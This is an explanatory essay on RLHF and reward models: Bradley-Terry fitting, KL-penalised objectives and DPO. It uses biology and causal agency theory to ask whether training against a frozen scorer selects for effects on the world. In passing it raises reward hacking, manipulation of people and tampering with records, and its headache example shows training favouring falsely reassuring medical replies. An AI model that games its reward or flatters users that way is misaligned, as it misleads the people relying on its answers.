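# Whether optimizing against a learned reward model counts as acting on the world

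## What is a learned reward model?

A learned reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply to it and returns a single number, meant to stand for how good the reply is. AI developers fit the network to records of people, or of other AI models, choosing between replies. They then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the recorded choices come from people, the procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever earned more of it.)

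The method is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a worried person, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), one of the method's main advantages is that recognizing good behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it or specifying it by hand.

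AI safety researchers are also interested in this arrangement because a program rewarded for results in the world can learn to produce them by means its makers never wanted. It is less clear whether the same concern applies when a fixed network scores the program's replies, no person reads them, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the score.

### A policy and its replies

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which this continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply or the text reaches a length limit. The reward model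 scores the whole sequence only after that.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the complete reply. So the model is a rule that, for any prompt $x$, gives each possible reply $y$ a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy. The term is useful here because it doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

Because the software samples its replies at random, the same prompt can produce quite different ones. Suppose a user writes that they have had headaches almost every day for a month and asks whether to worry. One reply is confident and reassuring: "These are almost certainly tension headaches, which are very common. Drink more water, rest your eyes, and try not to worry." Another is blunt: "A month of daily headaches needs a doctor. Nobody can rule out a serious cause over chat, so book an appointment this week." Suppose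 three replies in ten are reassuring and seven are blunt. Training against a score changes those proportions.

### Fitting the reward model

Much later work follows the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes it in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers, and trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to imitate those answers. This produced a starting policy that could at least answer a question instead of just continuing the text.

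Contractors then ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. Each pair becomes a record of the prompt, the reply the contractor preferred, and the other reply. For the headache prompt, the record might have the reassuring reply as the winner and the blunt reply as the loser. It doesn't include the contractor's reason for the choice or how the user felt a month later.

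To build the reward model, the team took a language model, removed its last layer, and had it output one number in place of a next token. Fitting then means adjusting the network until its numbers predict the recorded choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x, A)$ is the score of reply $A$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $A$ to $B$ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

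$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73 percent, 2 points to about 88 percent, and 3 points to about 95 percent. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the idea to short clips of simulated behaviour, likens the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. As with Elo, only the gaps matter. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, so a score of 2.1 alone doesn't show whether a reply is good.

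For each record, the fitting procedure charges the network a loss of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the reply the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge passed over. If the network scores the preferred reply 1 point higher, the loss is about 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by 1 point, the loss is about 1.31. Repeated over many thousands of pairs, small adjustments that lower this loss push the scores of preferred replies up relative to their rivals. They also have an effect on replies nobody ever compared, since the network has to pick up on features that many preferred replies share.

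A learned reward model predicts people's choices only moderately well, and people often disagree about those choices. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups about 72 percent of the time and those of the fifth group about 70 percent of the time, so they were nearly as accurate for people whose choices they had not been trained on.

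### Training against frozen scores

Once the reward model is ready, the developers freeze it, which means they stop updating it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that this step is an awkward fit for human preferences. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is supposed to return a fixed value for a given situation and action, but people's preferences change over time.

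The policy now samples new replies to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the frozen reward model scores each reply, and the algorithm adjusts the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the adjustment as the product of two factors. The first is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make the reply more probable. The second is a number for how good the reply was, usually measured relative to the average. The adjustment then makes above-average replies more probable and below-average replies less probable.

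If the reassuring headache reply scores 2.1 and the blunt one 1.1, each update makes the reassuring one slightly more likely. After enough updates, it might be drawn eight times in ten instead of three. The score enters this calculation only as a multiplier, so the algorithm would run the same way whether the number came from a person, a computer program or a pair of dice. The same training method can therefore be used with very different sources of feedback, and its name indicates very little about what it selects for.

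There is another simplification, easy to miss. A thermostat that learns by reinforcement turns on the heater, the room warms, and the warmer room is the situation in which it acts next. In standard RLHF, Lambert notes, there is no such transition: the next prompt comes out of a dataset whatever the last reply said. Ouyang and colleagues call theirs a "bandit environment", after the slot machine. A prompt arrives, the policy replies, the reward model returns a number, and the episode is over. The person with the headaches never writes back. (Developers can train on longer conversations, in which earlier replies do shape later turns, but the basic recipe has one prompt and one reply.)

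Left to itself, this process tends to go wrong. The reward model is only reliable on text somewhat like the text in its training records, and a policy that moves far enough away can reach strange replies that score well for no good reason. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and most RLHF implementations still do. In full, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

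$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average score of its replies to prompts $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, minus a penalty for how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, weighted by the constant $\beta$.

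For a single sampled reply, the penalty is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a reassuring reply ten times as probable, the penalty is about 0.23, which reduces a score of 2.1 to 1.87. A higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting policy, while a lower one lets the scores dominate. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the starting policy by the scores. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still starts from essentially the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry loss, although much around them has changed.

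### Other places a score can come from

The scorer has changed most. The four sources of feedback that matter here are a frozen reward model, an AI judge, live raters and an environment.

An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade replies. It may follow a general instruction to pick the more helpful answer, or a constitution, which is a written list of principles. Developers can use its verdicts as preference data to train a reward model, or use them directly as the reward. When they use the verdicts directly, they increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a set-up in which every criterion has a weight, which can be negative. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and a formula combines the answers and weights into one number.

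Live raters are people who read the policy's current replies and whose ratings feed its further training. Ziegler and colleagues tried a version of this in 2019. In their offline condition, they fitted the reward model once, using replies from the original language model. In their online condition, they kept collecting human choices on the changing policy's replies and refitted the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the online policy's output to the offline policy's 71 percent of the time. For simple matters of style, they preferred the two about equally. Even in the online condition, people's new choices affected the policy only through the reward model, after its next refit.

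An environment scores an output by what happens afterward, such as whether code passes its tests or a game ends in a win. The common form for language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers mathematics and programming. This category is loose, because running a program makes something happen, if only inside a computer, while checking a sum against a stored answer barely counts as an event.

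Frozen reward models, AI judges and environments were all in regular use in 2025 and 2026. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as standard for mathematics and code, with rubrics and an AI judge increasingly common where answers are harder to check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as ways to train a language model after its initial training on text. It is less clear whether live raters were in regular use. Lambert reports that AI feedback has not fully replaced human preference data, and that companies often regard this data as a major technical advantage. Lambert also reports that leading models go through many rounds of training. People can therefore judge replies from a fairly recent version of a model, but their feedback is used in batches and doesn't go straight into the next update.

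Developers often use several of these sources to train a single model. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, a global score and checks by code into one reward. A modern chatbot may therefore have no single source of reward, and a claim about frozen reward models may not hold for all of its training.

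### Scoring the headache replies

Health advice is a realistic test case for comparing what each kind of scorer would base its scores on when given the reassuring reply and the blunt one. In one experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter model trained on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions, while an AI judge scored its replies against rubrics.

With a frozen reward model, the score depends on the prompt, the reply and the network's fixed parameters. Those parameters reflect the preferences of contractors, who also had only text to judge from. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labelers were not the users who had written the prompts, so a labeler could misjudge what a user wanted. For a while they also asked labelers to flag potentially harmful replies, but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use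 the output. If labelers tended to like warmth and confidence, the reassuring reply may well score higher, whoever is asking and whatever is causing the headaches.

If an AI judge replaces the reward model, the score depends on the same two texts plus the judge's instructions. A rubric might award five points for advising a doctor's visit when symptoms persist and deduct three for dismissing serious causes without grounds. The blunt reply would then win easily. Without a rubric, a judge told to pick the more helpful answer could choose either reply. Under a constitution, the choice would depend largely on whether the principle being applied concerned kindness or medical caution.

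A live rater adds a new human judgment of this particular reply. If the rater is the user, their relief at the reply can directly raise the rating. A rating given a month later could also reflect whether the user saw a doctor and what the doctor found, but most ratings are given sooner.

Only an environment's score would depend on what happened after the reply, such as whether the user booked an appointment or whether the headaches stopped. The wording of the reply would matter only through its effects. Such a score is hard to get, partly because of privacy and delay. A simulated patient could stand in for the user, but the "events" would then be the output of another model.

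If the frozen reward model scores the reassuring reply 2.1 and the other reply 1.1, training makes replies like the reassuring one more common. Such a reply would probably calm the person who read it, and it might keep them from seeing a doctor they needed. It also resembles text that contractors picked in the past, and it gets a higher score from a network that will never be updated on what happens to readers. All of this can be true of the same reply, which leaves open the question of which of these properties training selected it for.

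## What does it mean to be selected for effects on the world?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Every heart that does one also does the other, but biologists say that hearts spread because they pump, and that the noise is a by-product. The heart isn't trying to do either. We can therefore ask three separate questions about an organ: what it does, which of those effects explains why it is there, and what it aims at, if anything.

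Even if training made reassuring replies about headaches common because they calm readers, that wouldn't show that the trained model wants anyone to be calm. Aims can also arise without having been selected for. In *Philosophy of Biology*, Sober (2000) recounts a dispute between Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace over talents such as inventing scientific theories, which did nothing to help early humans survive. Wallace thought natural selection could not explain these talents, while Darwin thought they came along with practical abilities that did help. If Darwin was right, a physicist can spend a lifetime pursuing a theory even though evolution never favoured anyone for theorizing.

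### Selection of and selection for

The usual vocabulary for distinguishing the causes of selection from its by-products comes from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who illustrated it with his son's toy in a 1984 essay (passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom. Shaking it sends the smallest balls to the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are black, so the black balls reach the bottom because they are small. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* black balls and selection *for* small ones.

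Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says there is selection *for* a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Selection *of* a trait is a weaker condition, which Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines as individuals with the trait doing better on average than individuals without it, for whatever reason.

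Selection can even spread a trait that lowers fitness. In one of Sober's examples, zebras are fast or slow, and resistant or vulnerable to a disease. A fast, resistant zebra has a fitness of 4, a fast, vulnerable one 3, a slow, resistant one 2 and a slow, vulnerable one 1, so resistance is an advantage at either speed. But if every zebra in the herd is either fast and vulnerable or slow and resistant, the fast ones take over, and vulnerability spreads through the herd although it harms every animal that has it. Similarly, if a policy's reassuring replies nearly always leave out the advice to see a doctor, training with a reward model that gives higher scores to reassurance may make the omission more common, even if the omission itself slightly lowers a reply's score.

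Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one is selected for, because natural selection has no mind to tell them apart. Sober answers that this is an ordinary causal question. Someone who gets tipsy on whiskey with ice can find out which ingredient caused it by having one without the other. Biologists could likewise muffle a heart's noise without affecting its pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and geneticists do something similar when they knock out one gene at a time. The sorting toy has no mind either, yet Fodor had granted that its mechanism determines what it sorts for.

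The definition applies to language models if we replace reproductive success with score. Training selects for a feature of replies if having that feature causes a reply to score higher, and so makes replies with it more likely. A developer with a frozen reward model can test this in seconds by changing the feature, leaving the rest of the reply alone and scoring it again. The reassuring reply still scores 2.1 if nobody ever reads it and it calms no one, but its score may well drop if it is rewritten in colder language. If the score does drop, then on that evidence training selected for the wording, and the power to calm a reader came with it, as the colour of the balls came with their size.

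*Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010), a post on the philosophy of biology blog Evolving Thoughts, denies that the distinction exists independently of an observer. It argues that every physical difference contributes something, and that people pick out "the" cause afterwards, usually without enough information. This is a fair warning about evolutionary history, but it has much less force where anyone can rerun the scorer on an altered reply. *The natures of selection* raises a harder problem, arguing that no principled rule determines which features of a population should count as contributors to fitness. Rescoring won't settle whether the reward model responds to warmth, to the phrase "try not to worry" or to some unnamed pattern in the text. This matters less here, because all three describe the text rather than a reader.

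Sober's definition concerns which traits do the causing, and a related idea from the philosopher Larry Wright concerns what those traits do. In a 1973 article Wright proposed that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts are there because they pump, so pumping is their function and thumping isn't. The account applies equally well to a brick that someone leaves by a door because it holds the door open. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits the article with reorienting the debate and describes much of the later literature as refining it. Sober similarly defines a trait as an adaptation for doing something if the trait evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it did that thing.

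By this standard, reassurance in a trained policy has the function of calming readers only if calming readers raised the scores. When a frozen reward model does the scoring, reassuring replies become more common because they got high scores in training. One might trace the explanation further back, to the contractors, since the reward model scores reassurance highly because reassurance once pleased a person. Wright's formula alone doesn't determine how far back such an explanation may reach.

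### The mouse on the ice

A more recent approach tests a system by experiment instead of examining its history. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent in this sense, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Definitions that consider only what a system actually does have trouble excluding the rock, since it blocks the pipe perfectly.

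Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it can get the cheese either by landing right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

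$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Heading left gives 0.30, so a mouse that knows the odds goes right. A mouse that always goes right out of habit does the same, so we can't tell them apart by watching them on this ice.

If the cheese is now usually on the left, so that $q$ is 0.1, the odds of success for heading left and heading right swap. A mouse that adapts starts heading left, while one acting from habit keeps heading right. Left also becomes the better choice if the ice is so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25, because the mouse must then head left in order to slide right. If both changes happen together, right is the better choice again. A small change may not affect which choice is better. With $p$ at 0.6 and the cheese usually on the right again, heading right still succeeds 58 percent of the time, so even an adaptive mouse has no reason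 to switch. Unchanged behaviour is therefore evidence of habit only if the change should have made an adaptive mouse switch.

Kenton and colleagues make this precise with two layers of variables. The first layer describes a single run and consists of the mouse's choice, the square it ends up on, and whether it gets the cheese. Each of these has a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on whatever comes before it. Here the mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the slip parameter $p$ and the cheese parameter $q$. Moving the cheese on a single run, after the mouse has formed its habits, changes what happens on that run but gives the mouse no chance to respond. Changing $q$ means moving the cheese on every run, letting the mouse learn, and looking at the rule it settles into. If the rule differs when only $q$ has changed, they draw an arrow from $q$ to the decision rule.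 The arrow means that where the cheese tends to be affects how the mouse chooses, even though the mouse gets the cheese only after choosing.

The same method distinguishes ends from means. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of which square it is on. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

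The mouse in this example both learns and acts, but in most machine learning different things do the learning and the acting. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt. They make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally is not once the updates stop. This point is about a policy that no longer changes, whether or not the reward model that scored it was frozen.

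The words "in general" matter for language models. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can tell a person that an action now has different consequences. One can also tell a chatbot this in the prompt, and it may answer differently with no change to its parameters. So the definition does not rule out that a particular trained model is an agent in its own right. But the fact that the training process adapts is only weak evidence of what the trained model aims at.

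It is also unclear how to apply the definition outside a toy world. zac_kenton (2022) summarized the paper under the same title on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and Ryan Carey objected in the comments that the method needs someone to say beforehand what counts as a policy. Carey doubted that there is a right answer to whether a spinal reflex counts as one, or an ant's decision to fight. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed that the formalism depends on how the variables are divided, and suggested that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. Everitt also pointed out that a repeated game provides a natural division, which the paper's appendix shows for a bandit algorithm. InstructGPT's training has the same one-step form, and the policy there is what changes from one round to the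 next, so Carey's objection is much weaker in this case.

### Two tests

Sober's interventions and the mouse experiment suggest two tests for any way of training a language model. Neither has a standard name.

One test, the causal-path test, is whether the score depends on something in the world that the output changed. To apply it, we pick something on the path from output to score, prevent the output from changing it, and see whether the score changes. For example, a reply might earn a point if a clinic's records show that the patient booked an appointment. If the same reply is sent on a day when the clinic's phones are down, the patient can't book and the reply earns no point. This shows that the score depended on the booking, which the reply had caused when the phones were working.

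The other test, which we can call the adaptation test, is whether training would have produced different outputs if the world had responded differently. To apply it, we change how the world responds, run the training again and compare the policies. For example, training on the clinic's records would produce gentle replies if patients booked only after gentle replies, and blunt replies if they booked only after blunt ones.

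The clinic passes both tests, but the tests can disagree, because there can be a causal path through the world without selection for anything in it. If each reply triggered a machine that rolled a die, and the number rolled was the score, the reply would affect the score through a physical event. Loading the die to favour sixes would raise every reply's expected score equally, so training still wouldn't favour one reply over another, and its output wouldn't change in any systematic way.

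The reverse can happen when a scorer has learned from past reactions, because different reactions would have produced a different scorer even if nobody reacts to the current output. Kenton and colleagues describe a content recommender of this kind. Anyone who uses the adaptation test therefore has to say what stays fixed in the rerun. If patients respond differently, the reward model could stay the same or developers could fit a new one to the new responses, and these two experiments need not give the same result.

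### The choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues stress that the verdict also depends on which variables an analyst includes. Their example has three: a blueprint, the thermometer that a workshop builds from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. It can be described in several ways, none of them false. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If the model omits the readings, the goal appears to be producing a certain kind of thermometer. If it omits the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision.

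The paper does not discuss the headache replies, but its method can be applied to them. Suppose the only variables are the reply and its score, the only available replies are the reassuring one and the blunt one, and the starting policy gives the reassuring one 30 percent of the time. If the reassuring reply scores 2.1, the blunt one scores 1.1 and the KL penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal policy under the training objective gives the reassuring reply about 76 percent of the time. If the scores are swapped, it does so only about 5 percent of the time. Training adapts to how replies are scored, so with this choice of variables the training process is an agent, with the reply as its decision and the score as its goal.

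We can now change how the patient's health responds to the reply, so that reassured patients ignore a treatable illness instead of just relaxing, while keeping the reward model the same. The scores are still 2.1 and 1.1, the optimum is still 76 percent, and training produces exactly the same policy. An analyst who had included only the reply and the patient's health as variables would therefore find no agent.

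Both analysts are right about the same training run. The question still has a factual answer, which an experiment could establish once someone has named the variables and said what stays fixed. The example shows that a claim that training does or doesn't select for effects on the world is inadequate unless it specifies which effects.

Leaving out a variable can also mislead. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a model omits the real goal, whatever leads directly to it will look like the goal. If an environment scored replies by the patient's reported health, a model containing only replies and health would make health look like the goal of training. Adding the report would show that health mattered only while it affected the report.

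### Three meanings of "the world"

"The world" is itself ambiguous, and a good part of the disagreement over reward models could come from using it in different senses.

In the broadest sense, "the world" means everything outside the policy. When a reward model scores a reassuring reply, its activations (the numbers its layers compute) differ from those a blunt reply would have produced. Those activations are outside the policy, so in this sense the reply changes the world for a fraction of a second.

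A narrower sense requires lasting state, meaning something outside the policy that stays changed after the scoring and can affect later events. A line in the training log qualifies, and so does a rater's mood, since a rater who has read forty cheerful replies may tire of cheerfulness and mark the next one down. But an effect can be real without playing any part in selection. If no score ever depends on the log lines that replies leave, training doesn't select for leaving them.

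People outside the field probably have a third sense in mind, the task outcome, which is the state of affairs the reply is about. For the headache replies, this is whether the patient gets better. A task outcome is usually also a lasting state, but many lasting states, such as the rater's tiredness, have nothing to do with the task. Some replies are about facts that no reply could change, such as whether 91 is prime. A scorer can be right or wrong about such a fact without anything happening between the reply and the score.

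The safety concern about programs that get results by unwanted means applies mainly to the narrower senses. A policy can learn to manipulate a person or tamper with a record only if its outputs can change that person or record and the change affects some score.

### Is typing into a calculator acting on the world?

If the causal-path test uses the broadest sense of "acting on the world", any use of a computer passes, and the phrase no longer separates one case from another. Optimizing against a reward model passes because the reply changes the model's activations and the score depends on them. Typing 2 + 2 into a calculator also passes, because it shifts charges in a chip and the display depends on those charges.

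This objection is right about the broad sense. Any scorer is outside the policy and has some inner workings, so every kind of training counts as selection for effects on the world, even training on a stored answer key. In this sense, saying that a policy trained against a reward model acts on the world means only that reward models run on physical machines. A meaningful comparison with live raters or real environments requires a narrower sense.

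But the objection is about acting, and it doesn't carry over so easily to selection. People's typing habits don't ordinarily come from a process that rewards them for what the display shows. Suppose we train a program to press calculator keys and reward it whenever the display reads 100. If we then switch to a calculator with miswired keys and train the program again, it will learn different presses. It therefore passes the adaptation test, and the test still excludes some things, such as the rock in the pipe. Training selects the presses for their effect on the display, so it rewards a sequence that reaches 100 through a fault in the chip as much as one that adds 60 and 40. Whether something as small as a display counts as "the world" is partly a question about words, but training will select whatever produces the number regardless of what we call the display.

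The calculator comparison also depends on each sum leaving the device unchanged, which is roughly true of most calculators. If some sequence of keys could corrupt the memory and make the next sum come out wrong, typing it would have a lasting effect, and a training process that rewarded later displays could select for typing it. Whether a given reward model can be altered in this way depends on the software and hardware around it, so describing it as a mathematical function doesn't settle the question.

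## Is a frozen reward model just a fixed function to match?

The best case for answering yes is that the best policy under the training objective is fixed once a developer has frozen the reward model and chosen a starting policy and a KL penalty. Anyone with enough computing power could work out that policy without running any training or knowing anything about the people who will read the replies. It is then hard to see how training could be selecting replies for their effects on those people.

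### The formula for the best policy

For a single prompt, leaving the prompt out of the notation, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The score $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm, and the two sums become one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

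The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values needn't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each reply is the reply's starting probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

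Suppose only three replies to the headache question are possible. The first lists possible causes and gives no advice, with a starting probability of 0.6 and a score of 0. The second reassures the user and recommends seeing a doctor, with a probability of 0.3 and a score of 1. The third only reassures, with a probability of 0.1 and a score of 2. At $\beta = 1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by the sum gives final probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is weaker, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the final probabilities are about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

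The balanced reply becomes more likely at $\beta = 1$ and less likely at $\beta = 0.5$, although its score is the same. A reply becomes more likely only if its score is above $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.77 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

The formula has no term for a reply's effect on patients, which is why changing those effects in the earlier two-reply example left the policy the same. Here too, if pure reassurance started keeping sick people away from treatment, the optimum would still be 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

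Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Bayesian inference multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales. The formula has the same form, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponentiated scores as the evidence. On this reading, the developer defines a target distribution, and training is one way of approximating it.

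Korbak and colleagues credit the method's success to fitting a target distribution rather than to maximizing reward. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy under reinforcement learning puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply (here, pure reassurance every time), and language models trained this way lose fluency and variety. Fitting the policy to a target distribution without reinforcement learning gives results about as good as usual.

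The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion with a flexible enough network. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but points out that training only approaches it as it converges. In practice, adding an explicit penalty often has about the same effect as stopping the run once the policy has moved a certain distance. This makes the formula less reliable for predicting how any particular chatbot will behave, but an unfinished run against frozen scores has no more contact with patients than a finished one.

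### The same policy from stored comparisons

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the first term on the right is −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 for the three replies, which are the original scores minus 0.77. So anyone who has the starting policy and the optimal policy can recover the scores, up to a constant that doesn't change the gaps between them.

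Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to do away with the separate reward model. Their method, usually called DPO, treats $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ as the policy's own implied score for a reply and puts it into the usual loss for fitting a reward model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

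Training then adjusts the policy until its implied scores predict the recorded choices. If there are many records, they cover all three replies, and the choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for scores of 0, 1 and 2, the loss is lowest when the implied scores are also 1 point apart. At $\beta = 1$, only one policy has those gaps, and it again gives the replies probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

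During this kind of training, the policy writes no replies and no replies are scored. Since there are no replies to affect anyone, the training doesn't seem to need whatever effects the policy's replies might have on people. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case for yes.

The two routes don't always agree in practice. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, they do equally well if the networks can represent both the true scores and the best policy. Using a reward model does at least as well as DPO if only the policy network is too limited, while DPO does at least as well if only the reward model is. The second case is realistic, since InstructGPT paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. When data is limited, a separate reward model can need far fewer comparisons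 than DPO, as it does in a task they constructed where the true score depends on only a few of many features. All of these differences come from what the networks can represent and how much data there is.

### Why sampling new replies still helps

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a more general equivalence between offline and online training. Offline training learns directly from stored comparisons, while in online training the policy samples new replies and a reward model ranks or scores them. If optimization is exact and the policies and reward models can represent the same set of reward functions, both methods have the same optima. All the reward model's information about people's preferences also comes from the stored comparisons, so its rating of a new reply adds no new evidence about those preferences. They write that, in principle, on-policy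 samples (replies drawn from the current policy) are "not technically necessary".

In their experiments, however, online training did better than offline training. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to a 2026 conference, reports results for a small language model of 1.4 billion parameters that learned to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared its summaries with ones that people had written. After offline DPO, the model won 49.7 percent of the comparisons, and a second pass over the same data raised this to 52.2 percent. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a frozen reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new training pair. Online training reached 56.1 percent when it started from the same model as the offline run, and 59.3 percent when it was applied after the offline run. The loss function and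 the human data were the same throughout.

Swamy and colleagues explain this by the fact that judging a summary is easier than writing one, though it could also be a sign that writing replies and having them scored does something stored records can't. Because judging is easier, a reward model can be fairly simple, and a network learns simple functions from less data. Online training first finds a simple reward model and then a policy that is optimal for it, so it only has to consider policies that are best by some simple standard, while offline training has to search among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking out the best summaries as one the same size as the policy.

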